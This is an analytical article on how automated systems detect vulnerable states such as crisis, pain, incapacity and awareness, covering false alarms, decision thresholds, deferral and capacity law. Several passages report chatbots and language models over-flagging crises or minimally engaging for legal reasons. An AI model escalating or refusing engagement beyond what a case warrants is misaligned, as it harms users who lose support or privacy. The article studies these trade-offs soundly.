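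None of the seven outcomes measured how accurately the robot recognised pain, confusion or distress. Kim and Jeon weren't looking for accuracy studies, so their review doesn't prove that none exist. A trial in which a robot calms people can't show that the robot recognised who was upset, because a soft toy might calm them too.

Many smaller studies measure whether people like the robots. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2025) describes one in which over 80% of participants were satisfied with a robotic pet. In another, 29% of people with dementia doubted that the robot could express emotions or understand others. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (2025), 11 people with dementia and 11 caregivers rated how sociable, useful and trustworthy they found three conversational systems. Acceptance matters because an unused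 robot helps nobody. However, people may come to trust a friendly robot that misreads them, so high trust ratings are reassuring only if someone has also measured the robot's accuracy.

### One check a minute

A monitor that checks a resident once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. At a specificity of 99.9%, it would raise about 1.4 false alarms a day for each resident, or about 43 in a home with 30 residents. If each resident fell once a month, the home would have only one real fall a day. PainChek Infant is meant for single checks, and its specificity of about 90% may be good enough for that. If it were used once a minute, it would raise more than 130 false alarms a day for each baby.

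The system tested by Kamo and colleagues did much better. It sent about 47 false alerts in 6,272 hours, or roughly one per room every five or six days. They didn't calculate its specificity because there is no way to count the non-falls in a day. Specificity would be 99.99% if each minute counted as one check, and 99.9998% if each second did. A specificity figure for a continuous monitor therefore means little without the length of each check, and false alarms per person per day is a more useful measure.

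In practice, false alarms also come in clusters, because whatever caused the first is often still there a minute later. Waiting for a second positive check would remove nearly all false alarms if they were independent, but far fewer if the cause persisted, such as a blanket that stayed on the resident's legs all night.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have decades of experience with monitors that raise too many alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. A patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm that signals a dangerous heart rhythm. Trained nurses checked 12,671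 alarms of this kind and found that 88.8% were false.

An alarm can also be correct without requiring a response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms required action.

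Staff who hear many needless alarms can start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026) reports a survey of staff in São Paulo in which 85% of nurses and 69% of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response.

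In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital. They counted the alarms from each patient that had needed no action in the previous two hours, then timed the nurse's response to that patient's next potentially critical alarm.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ordinary ward |
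|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. Some of the delay may also have been reasonable, because a nurse who has answered ten false alarms caused by a toddler's movement has reason to expect that the eleventh is false too. But a real alarm sounds the same as a false one, so the nurse could also be slow to respond to an emergency.

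Klopfenstein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether reducing false alarms makes staff respond faster. Changing what staff do may also shorten response times. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) found response times 15–23% shorter among nurses who received a simple reminder of good practice.

### Drowsy and unresponsive drivers

Drowsiness monitors in cars are unusual among monitoring systems because a regulator has set a minimum accuracy for them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how manufacturers must test the drowsiness warnings that EU law requires in new vehicles able to exceed 70 km/h. Many systems infer drowsiness mainly from steering, often combined with journey length and time of day, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report by the British transport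 research organisation TRL.

The test compares the car's warnings with drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness. Drivers rate themselves about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn them at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is at least 7. Reaching 8 without a warning normally counts as a miss, unless the next rating is lower. Manufacturers can use other measures instead, such as brain recordings or ratings by at least three sleep experts watching a video, if they show that these match the scale.

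To pass, a system needs an average sensitivity above 40%, or above 35% if the test takes place on an open road. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show statistically that sensitivity is above 20% for 95% of participants. A system can therefore pass while missing more than half of the episodes in which a driver is struggling to stay awake. The Commission says it set a realistic level because the technology is immature and measures drowsiness only indirectly.

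The test also requires only ten participants with one drowsy episode each, so a system tested in a simulator could pass by detecting five of the ten episodes. A system with a true sensitivity of only 30% would pass about 15% of the time.

The EU regulation sets no minimum specificity. It requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but a system that warned every driver every few minutes would easily meet the numerical requirement. Drivers can switch the warnings off until the car restarts, so a system that raises too many false alarms may protect few people. In March 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a text based on the EU regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules.

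If a driver faints or has a stroke, the car needs to do more than warn them. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft protocol from the organisation that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, defines an unresponsive driver as one who stops responding, probably because of sudden illness or extreme fatigue. The protocol covers cars that warn an impaired driver, intervene, or make their other safety systems react earlier.

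Pain, fear and loneliness need different help, so a care robot beside a moaning resident can't easily help without working out the cause. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, by contrast, can respond to an inactive driver without knowing the cause, because sleep, a faint and a stroke are all good reasons to stop the car. When the driver stops steering and using the pedals, it sounds a warning and jolts the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, it brings the car to a halt with the hazard lights on. A driver who was merely inattentive can cancel the manoeuvre by taking the wheel.

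## When should a system act, ask or hand over?

Few systems have a response that suits as many situations as stopping an inactive driver's car. Most have to choose among responses that help people in one state but can harm people who aren't in it. The choice depends on how likely the person is to be in that state and how much harm each kind of error would do.

### A threshold for each response

Suppose a chatbot estimates a probability *p* that a user is in crisis. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Acting is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which means:

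act if *p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, a statistics paper, derives the same rule for medical treatment. C(miss) is the harm that a given response would have prevented, so each response has its own threshold. The table applies the rule to a user with a 15% chance of being in crisis, using invented cost ratios.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Threshold | Justified at 15%? |
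|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a helpline | 1 to 99 | 1% | Yes |
| Alert a relative | 1 to 4 | 20% | No |
| Override the user's choice, for example by sending an ambulance they have refused | 4 to 1 | 80% | No |

A chatbot that recorded only the label "vulnerable" would have to treat users with a 90% chance of being in crisis the same as users with a lower chance. It would then either alert too many relatives or offer too few people a helpline.

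The same reasoning applies to an unresponsive patient who has a 15% chance of being aware. A nurse should explain what she is doing and treat likely pain, because this does little harm if the patient is unaware. But she should not take an eye movement as consent to an operation.

Some platforms already escalate their response as the apparent risk rises. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes how Instagram blocks teenagers' searches for terms related to suicide and shows them helplines. After a few such searches in a short period, it alerts parents who use its supervision tools. Meta contacts the emergency services if it learns that someone is in imminent danger. It accepts that some alerts to parents will be unnecessary, but notes that too many would make them less useful.

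OpenAI's Trusted Contact also works in steps. It warns the user before it sends any alert, which gives them a chance to speak to their chosen contact first.

### Whose probabilities and whose costs?

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the chatbot gives each person in a group a 15% chance of being in crisis but 25% of them are, it will fail to alert relatives when it should.

Any fixed cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a 5% threshold makes sense only if leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models looked for signs of crisis in the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2% of them, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%.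 They largely agreed on which items contained a crisis (kappa 0.73–0.90), so the differences probably come from how readily each model flags a doubtful case. Compared with a psychologist, the models erred more often by raising an alarm than by failing to raise one.

Data alone cannot settle the right ratio, because it depends on how people value the outcomes, and clinicians and patients differ about that. The law settles part of the question in advance, for example by presuming that adults can make their own decisions.

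Whoever sets the threshold is often not the one harmed by the errors. A miss mainly harms the suicidal user and their family, and a false alarm mainly harms somebody who was never in danger. The company mostly faces legal and reputational risks. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), an opinion article, argues that these risks are why some chatbots engage as little as possible with users who seem to be in crisis. A company that fears a lawsuit over a death, but not over an unnecessary referral, has reason to refer people too readily.

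### What a false alarm can do

Developers often assume that false alarms do little harm. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a model for predicting postpartum depression, uses this assumption to justify a low threshold. The assumption is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a friendly phone call.

Even giving someone a helpline number can do harm, though. A mental health professional quoted in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) thought that just giving people a crisis number could make them feel "the AI is hanging up on them". The number may also do less good than a system's designers hope. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 Americans who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and 28 had never tried a helpline. Suppose the 1 to 99 ratio in the table assumes that the person will call. If only one in ten people calls, the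 threshold for referral rises from 1% to about 9%. If only one in 20 calls, it rises to about 17%, and a 15% chance no longer justifies the referral.

Alerts sent to other people can do more damage. Many American schools use a program called Gaggle to scan students' accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) looked at more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. Officials considered almost two thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025). Some of these students may have been in danger, but critics say offhand remarks often set off the process.

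An alert can also reveal something the student wanted to keep private. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, an advocate said that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to their family during a trial of Gaggle in Durham, North Carolina. The school board stopped using the program because it feared damaging students' trust in adults.

If an alert brings the police, the outcome depends heavily on who arrives. One person interviewed for *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* described officers who beat and handcuffed them "like I was a criminal", and two others who spoke kindly. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites earlier research in which police involvement led to arrests, injuries and shootings.

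Involuntary hospitalisation can be harmful even when doctors have examined the person first. *A Danger to Self and Others*, by Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, estimates its effect in "judgement call" cases, where one doctor would hospitalise the person and another would not. In these cases, hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%, and the risk of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. The result doesn't apply to people whom nearly every doctor would hospitalise, but a system's estimate matters most in borderline cases. The threshold rule assumes that acting helps the people who are in the state, and if acting harms them too, no probability is high enough to justify it.

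### People who stop disclosing

False alarms also affect people who hear about them. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* withheld suicidal thoughts from professionals because they feared being reported or hospitalised. Patients in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* worried that their GP would contact their family or other services without consent. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, the most prominent reason for concealment was wanting to avoid hospital. People who post about hiding their problems aren't typical patients, and none of these studies shows how many people keep silent. The fear can be out of proportion to the risk, although callers to a crisis line can't know in advance what will happen to them. Only about 1% of contacts with 988, the American crisis line, lead to an involuntary rescue, according to CBS News'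 *Will 988 call the police?*.

If a platform alerts others too readily, its users may start to hide the signs it looks for. A school counsellor quoted by Fortune (2025) praised the monitoring software Gaggle for catching suicide risk and self-harm, but said that students "find a workaround" once they know it is flagging them. False alarms can therefore lead a platform to miss real cases later, and an accuracy test on old messages would not reveal this.

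*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert might have saved her life, but she might have told the chatbot nothing if she had expected it to alert someone. A policy on alerts should account for both possibilities, though nobody knows how many people an alert would save or how many would stay silent if they expected one.

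### Asking, waiting and testing again

A system can often reduce its uncertainty before it does anything drastic, most simply by asking. Suppose the chatbot asks the user with a 15% chance of being in crisis whether they are thinking of suicide. If 70% of people in crisis and 10% of others would say yes, a "yes" raises the probability to 55% and a "no" lowers it to about 6%. A "yes" justifies alerting a relative, but not overriding the user's choice. The chatbot should still offer the helpline after a "no", because some people in crisis will answer no.

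Language models don't yet seem good at deciding when to ask. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 invented medical cases, each at four stages of completeness. At each stage, the models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in half of the complete cases, although no more was available.

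Yang and Wu also compared questions Qwen chose with questions picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after questions it had chosen, compared with 57.1% after random ones. But 65% of its diagnoses were right after chosen questions, compared with 67% after random ones, so choosing the question seems to have made Qwen give a diagnosis more often without improving its accuracy.

The option to ask didn't make Qwen safer overall either. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses. The extra options turned 14 of these into correct diagnoses or referrals, but Qwen made about as many new errors in other cases and lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. The cases were artificial and the list of questions was fixed, so a chatbot that can ask anything might do better or worse.

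Waiting can also help, as long as the danger isn't immediate. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation between emergency medical staff and a patient, and decides at each point whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. In 60 test conversations, the model was right 70.0% of the time after 30% of the dialogue, compared with 61.7% for a clinician. By the end, the clinician was right more often (90.0% against 80.0%). The clinician could also choose to wait, which may partly explain the lower early score. The clinician rated the model's behaviour as harmful in 20 of the conversations.

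Repeating a test is useful when a person's state fluctuates, but it increases the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one positive result is enough, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Repeated EEG runs in patients who had received no commands showed the same effect. Requiring at least three positive results out of 14 can reduce the chance of a false alarm to 3%, while a test that detects the state only half the time would still find 99% of the people who have it. But this stricter rule helps much less if the cause of the first false alarm is still present in later tests.

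For this reason, a different kind of signal is often more useful than a repeat of the first. A robot that sees someone on the floor can ask whether they are hurt, and the blanket that confused its camera won't affect the answer. The system should use the second signal to update the probability, as with the chatbot's question, rather than require both signals to be positive. If each signal detects 80% of people in the state, and they miss people independently, requiring both would detect only 64%.

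### When to pass the case to a person

A system defers when it declines to decide and passes the case to a person. Deferring is worthwhile if the harm from the reviewer's errors, plus the burden of the review, is less than the harm from the system's own errors.

In the earlier example of a user with a 15% chance of being in crisis, suppose that needlessly alerting a relative does 1 unit of harm and missing a crisis does 4. The expected harm is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 if the system doesn't alert the relative and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 if it does. If a reviewer detects 80% of real crises and correctly dismisses 90% of the other cases, the expected harm from their errors is 0.15 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.85 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.205. The system should therefore defer to the reviewer if the reviewer's time, the delay and the loss of privacy together count for less than about 0.4 units on the same scale.

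Many systems use a simpler rule and defer whenever their confidence is low. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that a model using this rule can be overconfident about uncommon conditions, so it keeps the difficult cases and hands over easier ones. In a related problem, Lin's depression raters often agreed on the wrong answer for people who had screened positive.

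A system can instead use past cases to learn when a person is likely to do better than it would. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
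| Learned choice between AI and radiologists | 92.0% |
| Learned choice among all three | 97.5% |

The ordinary form of learned deferral gained nothing here. The version that could also choose whether to show radiologists the AI's opinion did much better, and deferred 38% of cases. This gain is surprisingly large for so few images. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' readings and treat them as one imaginary expert's, and they reported the best of many versions. They found gains on two larger datasets too, but had to simulate both the AI and the radiologists it helped.

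Methods that learn when to hand a case to a person need cases that both the machine and a person have already judged, as *L2D-Clinical* (2026) points out. They also need a trustworthy answer to compare those judgements with, which is harder to obtain for capacity or consciousness than for an X-ray.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a way to decide which cases are too uncertain for the machine to judge. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

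For example, a developer takes 99 labelled cases that the model hasn't seen and records the probability the model gave to the correct answer in each. The developer sorts these values from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.30. For each new person, the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives "crisis" a 45% chance, the set contains both "crisis" and "no crisis". Under the rule in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the system accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set and otherwise passes the case to the expert best suited to it.

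The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets of possible answers. But it only holds on average across many people, so it offers almost no protection for a rare state. If 0.15% of users are suicidal, a system that always answered "not suicidal" would have the right answer in its set 99.85% of the time and miss every suicidal user. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each state, but they need enough labelled cases of the rare state to do so.

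Conformal prediction also does not account for how much harm each kind of error would do. For the user with a 15% chance of being in crisis, the prediction set would contain only "no crisis" and the system would accept that answer, whereas under the threshold rule it would have offered a helpline.

The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble those in the labelled cases. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five kidney disease models were meant to produce sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. Four of them did so for patients from the original dataset, but for patients from another source, all five managed only 21–25%. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports a smaller drop, from 90.4% to 84.2%. On the unfamiliar images, that system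 left 88.5% of cases undecided, up from 67.6%. This is safer than guessing, but clinicians must still decide most cases.

Even with familiar patients, the guarantee applies only to the examiners' labels, some of which may be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also questions how much prediction sets help people decide. A calibrated probability is more useful for the threshold rule, because a reviewer can compare 15% with the threshold for each response.

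### Does the person who takes over do better?

Deferral helps only if the reviewer can correct the machine's errors, but reviewers who see the machine's answer often follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which encouraged trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

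People can also fail to benefit from a machine that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it.

Over-reliance and under-use need opposite remedies, so telling reviewers to trust the machine more, or less, won't fix both. It works better to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes longer, but it shows whether their review improves on the machine's judgement. Reviewers' accuracy should be measured only on the cases the machine hands over, because easy cases would inflate it.

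The person who takes over also has to be available. One clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that crises "don't just happen during therapists' office hours". Human Rights Watch (2026) counted only 28 American states with round-the-clock mobile crisis teams. Even OpenAI's one-hour target for Trusted Contact reviews may be too slow for someone in immediate danger.

A relative or friend may be nearer, but may also be part of the problem. About 40% of the people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues had turned to a chatbot after something distressing in a relationship. One, whose only support was her boyfriend, wrote, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI". An automatic alert to him could have made things worse, and the chatbot could have learned that by asking whom she wanted to tell. While a case waits for a reviewer, the system can keep talking to the person and take any step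 that its current estimate justifies.

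## What do law and ethics require when the evidence is uncertain?

Long before automated systems existed, lawyers and clinicians had to decide how to treat people whose condition was uncertain. Their default depends on whether the doubt is about capacity, pain or awareness. They presume that an adult can make a decision until somebody shows otherwise. The usual advice on pain is to believe the person's report. Many now recommend treating an unresponsive patient as possibly aware, even if no examiner has seen a sign of awareness.

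### The presumption of capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone proves otherwise. A court decides this on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity must be more likely than not.

A flag from a fairly accurate test may not meet that standard. Suppose ten of 100 patients on a ward lack capacity, and a screening program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It would flag eight of the ten and nine of the other 90. Only eight of the 17 flagged patients (47%) would lack capacity. Based on the flag alone, each flagged patient is more likely than not to have capacity, so someone would still need to talk to them.

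The standard of proof stays the same however much is at stake, whereas a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error would change. If there is a 40% chance that the woman with the irregular heartbeat can't decide about her tablet, the law treats her refusal as valid even though she might have a stroke without it. The Act also forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.

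Before concluding that a person can't make a decision, an assessor must take all practicable steps to help them make it. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest finding a place where the person is comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. A machine might be more useful for giving this kind of help than for judging capacity. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* that poor communication is among the most common reasons for a finding of incapacity, and that doctors often overestimate how much patients understand about health. They suggest that software could spot such problems and supply explanations suited to the patient. They also think it could help screen patients, but don't expect it to replace human assessors soon.

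Carers can't go to court over every bath or tablet, so the Act protects them from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe both that the person lacks it and that the care is in the person's best interests. To restrain someone, a carer must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restricting someone's movement counts as restraint even if they don't resist, so a care home that let a robot keep a door locked would have to meet these conditions. The Act requires a human to hold the reasonable belief, and a carer who relied on a robot's alert without checking on the resident might struggle to show that their belief was reasonable.

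In 2014 a House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act found that care staff widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity and sometimes used it to justify leaving vulnerable adults at risk. A system that presumed capacity but never looked for evidence against it would repeat this mistake.

### Should anyone test capacity at all?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must stop using tests of mental capacity to take decisions away from people. It gave two main reasons. States apply the tests mostly to disabled people, which is discriminatory. The tests also deny a basic right to anyone who fails, on the assumption that an assessor can accurately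 judge the inner workings of another person's mind.

The committee wants supported decisions instead. Someone the woman with the irregular heartbeat trusts would help her understand the tablet, and her refusal would stand without her having to pass a test. If supporters can't find out what a person wants despite serious efforts, they should act on their best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, rather than on what others think is in that person's best interests.

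The low agreement among physicians about the capacity of people with mild Alzheimer's disease partly supports the committee's second reason. But the two interviewers at the Maudsley Hospital agreed about most patients, so some assessors can judge capacity consistently. Better agreement would not address the first reason, because assessors could agree perfectly and still test only disabled people.

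Critics say the committee's reading of Article 12 would harm some people. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that it could undermine other rights, including the rights to health and to life. Suppose a man with delirium after surgery tries to pull out his breathing tube because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him. His immediate preference is clear, but it probably conflicts with what he has wanted all his life. The committee's supporters can answer that the best interpretation of his will is that he wants to survive. But someone would first have to decide that his present actions don't express his will, which is very close to deciding that he lacks capacity.

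Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather proposed a compromise in 2018 that would offer people support first and test their capacity only if they still seemed unable to decide. This keeps the test's safeguards, such as a stated standard and a right of appeal, which an informal judgement about somebody's "real" will might lack, but the test can still give the wrong result.

States have responded to the convention in different ways. When Australia and Canada ratified it, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. Ireland's capacity law, in force since 2023, retains a test of ability but adds several levels of formal support. Peru abolished most guardianship of disabled adults in 2018, but still restricts the legal capacity of people in a coma who had not already chosen a supporter.

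### Treating a patient as possibly aware

In 1994 an American task force of several medical societies stated that patients in a persistent vegetative state were "unaware and insensate" and couldn't feel pain. Few specialists would now be so confident. *Can she hear me?* describes a study in which three patients failed a brain-imaging test of whether they could follow commands. One of them later recovered enough to speak, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

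The philosopher Matthew Braddock uses the term "precautionary personhood" for the view that clinicians should assume a patient is aware when they are uncertain, because denying standing to a conscious person is a worse error than granting it to an unconscious one. *Can she hear me?* supports this default and would apply it to patients who fail a brain test as well as to those who pass.

L. Syd M Johnson's *The Ethics of Uncertainty* (2022) draws on the idea of inductive risk from the philosophy of science. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis always risks being wrong, so how much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of error. A diagnosis of vegetative state can lead doctors to withdraw treatment or leave pain untreated, so in Johnson's view it is never a purely factual judgement. She would focus less on whether such patients count as persons and more on the risks of each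 decision, what the patient would have wanted, and prejudice against life with a disability. A doctor who thinks such a life is worthless may accept weaker evidence that the patient is unaware.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes precautions proportionate to the risk for people with disorders of consciousness, animals and other uncertain cases. He argues that if the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that a being can feel, it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that could cause the being to suffer. This applies even if people doubt that the being is conscious or disagree about the probability. For public policy, Birch would give panels of ordinary citizens much of the task of deciding which precautions are proportionate. He also argues that clinicians should not assume from a diagnosis of a disorder of consciousness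 that a patient feels nothing.

The 2018 American clinical guideline, led by the American Academy of Neurology, recommends repeated examinations with a standard scale. Doctors may add brain imaging or EEG if the results are ambiguous. It says doctors should treat pain whenever they have reasonable cause to suspect it, whatever the patient's level of consciousness, and tell families that it is uncertain how much the patient feels.

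The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline recommends combining bedside examination, EEG and brain imaging, and classifying patients by the highest level of consciousness that any of them indicates. This should reduce the number of conscious patients who are missed. But if each of the three methods had a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors were independent, about 14% of unaware patients would get at least one false positive. That may be acceptable if the result only leads staff to talk to the patient and treat pain, but it is a bigger problem when a family relies on the result to decide about years of further treatment.

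### When awareness is a reason to stop

In 2009 the philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argued that awareness may not be good for the patient, which would make it harder to know what precaution requires. An unaware patient can't suffer from being kept alive, but an aware one may be in pain, frightened or desperately bored, with no way to tell anyone. Evidence of consciousness could therefore strengthen the case for letting a patient die.

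*Can she hear me?* takes this possibility seriously. Most people cope with distressing thoughts partly by distracting themselves, but a patient who can't move or speak can hardly do that. The article estimates that roughly 60% of patients with cognitive motor dissociation won't recover even partial independence, and that 15–30% won't regain consciousness as judged at the bedside. It recommends providing comfort, music and familiar voices, and using the new technology to help patients communicate as well as to diagnose them.

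Some evidence suggests that outsiders imagine such lives as worse than they are. In a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, 47 of the 65 who rated their well-being said they were happy. But the respondents could communicate, and the least happy people may not have replied, so the survey is weak evidence about someone with whom nobody has ever made contact.

English courts have reached opposite decisions about two patients with the same level of awareness, and measuring awareness more accurately would not have settled either case. In 2011 a judge refused to let doctors withdraw feeding from a woman in a minimally conscious state, although her family said she would not have wanted to live that way. The judge gave great weight to preserving life and noted that she had some positive experiences. In 2016 another judge allowed withdrawal for Paul Briggs, a police officer who was also minimally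 conscious, because the judge concluded from the evidence that Briggs would have refused treatment.

Strong painkillers may make a patient drowsy, which can slow rehabilitation and hide the signs of awareness that examiners look for. *Can she hear me?* still recommends that doctors consider pain relief for all these patients and review it over time.

### Two meanings of "caution"

The case of the woman with the irregular heartbeat shows why a system needs more than the common instruction to err on the side of caution when it isn't sure.

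| | Staff accept her refusal | Staff give her the tablet anyway |
|---|---|---|
| She has capacity | She gets what she chose, even if she later has a stroke | They wrong her, even if the tablet prevents a stroke |
| She lacks capacity | She may have a stroke that she would have wanted to avoid | They may protect her, if the tablet is in her best interests |

Doctors may disagree about whether it is more cautious to give the tablet or to accept the refusal, depending on whether they worry more about strokes or about coercion. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that doctors have a duty both to respect patients' choices and to protect those who can't choose.

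The law has two different rules for distressed adults who refuse help. Those with capacity can normally refuse it, including life-saving treatment for a physical illness. But in England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors detain and treat some people with a mental disorder even if they have capacity. A chatbot that followed the first rule would leave a suicidal user alone if they asked, while one that followed the second might call an ambulance.

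Choosing steps that can be undone is a more useful form of caution. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone deciding for another person must consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity, and when. If a confused patient will probably think clearly tomorrow and the operation can wait, the surgeon can ask again then. But some decisions can't wait, because some treatments, such as those for stroke, may work only if given within hours.

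### Europe's rules for machines

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, requires openness about others, and imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't specify how a system should treat a person who might be vulnerable. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
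|---|---|
| Ban on harmfully exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used on them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
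| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Systems on the market before the dates when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also moved machinery, which may include some care robots, under a separate regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

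The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers a system only if it distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the examples of a robot that forces older people into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health, and a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The guidelines also define disability as a long-term impairment, and they exclude loneliness and grievances that anyone might have. A person who is delirious for two days, or suicidal after a divorce, may therefore fall outside this ban, although a separate ban on manipulation could still protect them.

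The ban also relies on group membership, which the Mental Capacity Act doesn't allow as proof of incapacity. Relying on it is easier to defend here because the ban restricts what companies may do to older or disabled people and takes no decision away from them.

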